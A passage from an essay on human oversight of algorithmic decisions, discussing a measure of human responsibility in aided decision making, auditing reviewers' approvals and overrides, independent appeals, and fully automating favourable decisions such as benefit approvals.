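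Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared the model with behaviour in two laboratory experiments. The model's predictions correlated strongly with participants' actual share of responsibility and with how responsible they felt. But participants who were bad at the task and had a much better system relied on it too little, so their share was larger than it should have been.

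That exception shows why a minimum human share would be a poor legal standard. A doctor who decided by tossing a coin would have a share of 100%. Agreement can also be counted as influence. If a doctor and a system are each right 95% of the time, with unrelated errors, their answers match in 90.5% of cases. When the two possible answers are equally common, her share is 45%, even if she never looks at the system's answer. The measure is more useful as a warning. If the share is very low, an organisation should ask what the reviewer is for, and a court should hesitate before blaming her alone.

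### What could replace the rule

Green wants to move the main safeguard from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan through a democratic process.

An agency could offer evidence like the randomised trial of a child-protection score in Colorado, but few agencies can run such a trial. They could more cheaply plant known errors in a reviewer's ordinary work, then count how many she catches and how many correct results she wrongly changes. A system that is right 98% of the time makes only about ten errors in 500 ordinary cases, so the tester has to add more. Reviewers may look harder once they notice that errors are more common, and the test will then overstate how well they normally do.

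Auditing overrides is easier, but an auditor also needs to examine the cases in which the reviewer agreed. Suppose a manager receives 1,000 recommendations to discipline workers and overrides 10. The auditor takes a random 100 of the 990 she approved, has someone judge the evidence without seeing the recommendation, and finds 8 mistakes, which suggests about 79 among all 990. Even if all 10 overrides were right, the manager caught only about 11% of the bad recommendations, yet an audit of the overrides alone would have found no mistakes. Such an audit of approved cases would be harder in courts because of selective labels, but courts could still check whether judges override recommendations more often for some groups than for others.

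Letting people appeal to an independent reviewer focuses human attention on disputed cases and brings in facts from the person affected. It also gives that person a hearing, which routine human approval of the system's answer doesn't. To be independent in practice, the reviewer should judge the evidence before seeing the system's answer and shouldn't work for a manager who wants to defend that answer. But people can appeal only if they know about the decision and have the time and confidence to challenge it. People also don't appeal against mistakes in their own favour, so appeals can't protect those harmed by a wrongly approved licence or a wrongly cleared abuse report.

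Douer and Meyer warn that people kept in charge of ever more capable systems may end up there only to satisfy a regulation. For some decisions, it may be more honest to automate a defined set of cases completely and hold the people who wrote the criteria responsible for the outcomes. An agency could, for example, approve straightforward benefit claims automatically but have a person decide every refusal. Staff would then have more time to properly consider claims that might be refused.

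Automating favourable decisions works best where a wrong one does little harm and someone can reverse it later. Kentucky's automatic release programme led to slightly more missed court dates but much less time in jail. Legislators can debate whether that trade-off is worthwhile before the programme starts. That debate is much harder when the same trade-off is made through thousands of separate approvals by people who had little chance to decide otherwise.
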